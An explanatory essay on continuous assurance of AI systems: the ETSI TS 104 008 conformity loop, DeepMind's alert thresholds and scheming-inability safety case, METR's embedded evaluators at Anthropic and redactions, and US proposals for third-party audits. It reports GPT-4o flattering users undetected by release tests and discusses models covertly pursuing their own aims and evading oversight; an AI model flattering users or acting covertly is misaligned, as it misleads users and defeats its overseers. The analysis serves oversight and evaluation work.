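In April 2026, the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks and insurers, told firms that point-in-time methods were "ill suited to probabilistic models that learn, adapt and degrade over time". It had found few firms with continuous monitoring. Brown (2026), in *Continuous AI Assurance Still Starts With a Point in Time*, quotes that letter and explains a standard that seems to offer what the regulator wants. ETSI, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute, published TS 104 008 in January 2026. It describes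 a process called continuous auditing-based conformity assessment:

1. The organisation collects every requirement the system must meet, from laws, standards and its own policies, in a Conformity Specification.
2. It translates those requirements into metrics, thresholds and an automated pipeline, and records them in an Operationalization Specification.
3. Stakeholders review and approve that second document.
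4. Software gathers evidence from the system and calculates the metrics.
5. It compares them with the thresholds and links any failures to the requirements.
6. It reports the results and updates the system's conformity status.
7. The organisation follows up on problems, and the cycle returns to the fourth step at its next trigger.

The provider can run the process as a self-assessment or have an outside body review the results. A certification body can also use the results to maintain a "living certificate", which it renews or revokes as new results come in.

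If a hiring tool's impact ratio falls from 0.83 to 0.79, continuous monitoring could detect the change within weeks instead of at the next yearly audit, as long as enough people apply. The auditor also has to correct for checking so often, or false alarms will accumulate. Monitoring works less well for measures that depend on information from people. It can recalculate selection rates every night, but not the share of qualified applicants the tool rejected, because it takes longer to find out who was qualified.

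It also takes a lot of resources to set up. According to Brown, the standard requires an organisation to have four things in place before it starts: a knowledge base of the applicable requirements, staff who can translate them into metrics, robust monitoring infrastructure and a risk management process with named owners. The Australian regulator found that many internal audit teams lack the skills to assess AI at all.

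Brown's objection concerns the third step. Stakeholders approve the metrics and thresholds once, and again only after significant changes to the system, its data or the requirements. An outside auditor likewise has to "verify or formally accept" the scope and the metrics. Such approval is a point-in-time audit of the measurement method, and all the loop's later reports depend on it. If the method includes an AI judge, someone has to test the judge too.

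Brown founded BABL AI, which sells audits of this kind, so he has an interest in the conclusion, but the argument holds up. Repeating OpenAI's release tests every hour would have returned good results all weekend while GPT-4o flattered its users, because none of those tests measured flattery. Checking a threshold more often shortens the time before someone notices that a system has crossed it, but doesn't add a threshold for a harm nobody listed. Someone first has to find that harm through complaints, logs or testers' unease, and under the standard the new metric then has to go back through the second and third steps.

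### Alert thresholds and the next model

Developers of the most capable models release new versions faster than they can repeat every dangerous-capability test. Google DeepMind therefore sets an alert threshold below each of its "critical capability levels", the levels at which a model could contribute to severe harm. If a model stays under the alert threshold, the company assumes that the models it develops before the next regular test will stay under the critical level, according to the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

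The assumption holds if

growth per month × months between tests < critical level − alert threshold

Suppose, on an invented scale, that the critical level is 100 and the alert threshold is 80. If models improve by 3 points a month and the company tests every six months, a model that scores just under 80 can reach 98 before the next test. If the pace doubles to 6 points a month, it can reach 116. The company would then have to test at least every 3.3 months to retest the model before it could reach 100.

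METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. The estimate doesn't cover Google, which may have set its buffers generously. But progress on a particular task can be sudden. OpenAI's models went from failing to succeeding on the Zero Energy network within months, and a buffer based on steady growth would have given little warning.

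*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) questions the assumption for another reason. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. DeepMind had argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims, because it was not good enough at acting covertly or at understanding its own situation. Six outside reviewers spent about a day a week on the argument for three months. The paper notes that understanding its situation and some of the skills needed for stealth also make a model more useful. The developer is therefore working to create abilities that the safety case relies on the model not having.

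The reviewers want a safety case to state which observed behaviour would invalidate it. They also could not tell whether the "model" in DeepMind's argument included tools, long-term memory and guardrails, so it is unclear whether adding long-term memory would invalidate the case. They praised DeepMind for publishing an unusually explicit argument. They had only limited contact with the company, which may have internal answers to some of these questions.

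Anthropic has limited its safety arguments by capability as well as by time. METR (2025) reviewed a pilot risk report whose verdict extended to future models within a stated scope. The company's February 2026 report assessed the risk that Claude Opus 4.6, "or a less capable Anthropic model", would cause a catastrophe by automating research. That claim doesn't cover a more capable model, even if no review is due when the model appears. A capability limit is a better trigger for review than a date, but someone has to decide which of two models is more capable, and a model can be worse overall but better at the task that creates the risk.

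### Evaluators inside the company

Outside reviewers usually have access to a company for a short period. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, with an assessment window of 16 February to 16 March. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. The assessment did not cover anything they trained after that window.

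In October, Anthropic moved to a more lasting arrangement. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access" and that METR would publish its risk assessments. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six METR employees have company equipment, desks, and access to internal tools similar to what Anthropic's own risk teams have. Anthropic compares them to the examiners who work inside large banks.

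Evaluators who are present all year can examine the training process and models before release, when a scheduled audit would come too late. They can also follow up an odd result without negotiating access again. Because they don't work from a fixed list, they might notice a harm that nobody has written a test for. But six people can examine only a small part of a large company's work, and following their interests doesn't replace repeatable measurement. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, said that reviewers need suitable expertise and that their results are hard to compare if their methods differ, according to EconoTimes.

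Under the agreement, Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can demand redactions within predefined categories of sensitive information, and it decides what belongs in them. In the 5 November assessment, METR could share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the confidential details could help its competitors move faster. In the spring report on four companies, by contrast, METR stated that, except where noted, no further redacted information had been important to its conclusions.

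METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had used its redaction powers and whether the findings depended on the redacted material. It also published a table of important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know that something is missing, but without seeing the evidence they can't judge which later changes would undermine the conclusion, and they have to wait for METR to revisit it.

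The writer SE Gyges had rejected the idea a month earlier, when Anthropic's chief executive first promised such access. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that METR has too few staff, that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has, and that METR isn't independent enough. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. SE Gyges thinks the rules for accountants would disqualify many of the people involved. METR also says on its website that companies it has assessed give it access and tokens, so it receives something of value from the firms it examines.

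METR's record is evidence against part of this. In May, METR (2026) published a review finding that the section on automated research in Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion. It then published an updated review that anticipated changes to the report. An organisation unwilling to criticise Anthropic is unlikely to have published that finding. We can't tell from the review what would happen if Anthropic took away METR's access after a more damaging finding, and a contract that one side can end wouldn't settle that. SE Gyges's strongest argument is therefore the one about authority, which would apply equally to an evaluator with no friends at the company.

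### Proposals to put assessors into US law

Legislation could give evaluators a right of access that a company can't withdraw. Whitford's *Auditing pitch sparks US debate about how to hold AI companies accountable* (2026) reported in August that state and federal lawmakers were proposing third-party auditors for advanced models. California state senator Jerry McNerney and assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan were amending their bills, SB 813 and AB 1405, to work together and set standards for independent assessments, according to MLex's *California lawmakers proposing third-party assessments of AI systems* (2026). Anthropic says that the AI companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence voluntarily pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators.

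A requirement to hire an auditor doesn't set the criteria for the audit. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a US think tank, examined OpenAI's blueprint for a federal framework, which includes third-party audits, severe-risk evaluations and comparable transparency reports. It found that the obligations, though presented as a list, form a sequence whose prerequisites OpenAI does not state. If lawmakers start with the audit requirement, companies may have to commission audits before anyone has agreed on the criteria, what should be audited or which events should trigger another audit.

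Funding is also unsettled. Some proposals follow the model of FINRA, through which the American securities industry regulates its brokers under government supervision. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* warns that such proposals assume industry funding, which raises concerns about conflicts of interest. It also asks whether the new body would have guaranteed access to the most capable systems or depend on each laboratory's discretion, and how it should handle findings that might need to be classified. Anthropic has set itself a deadline of 15 December 2026 to propose how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence.
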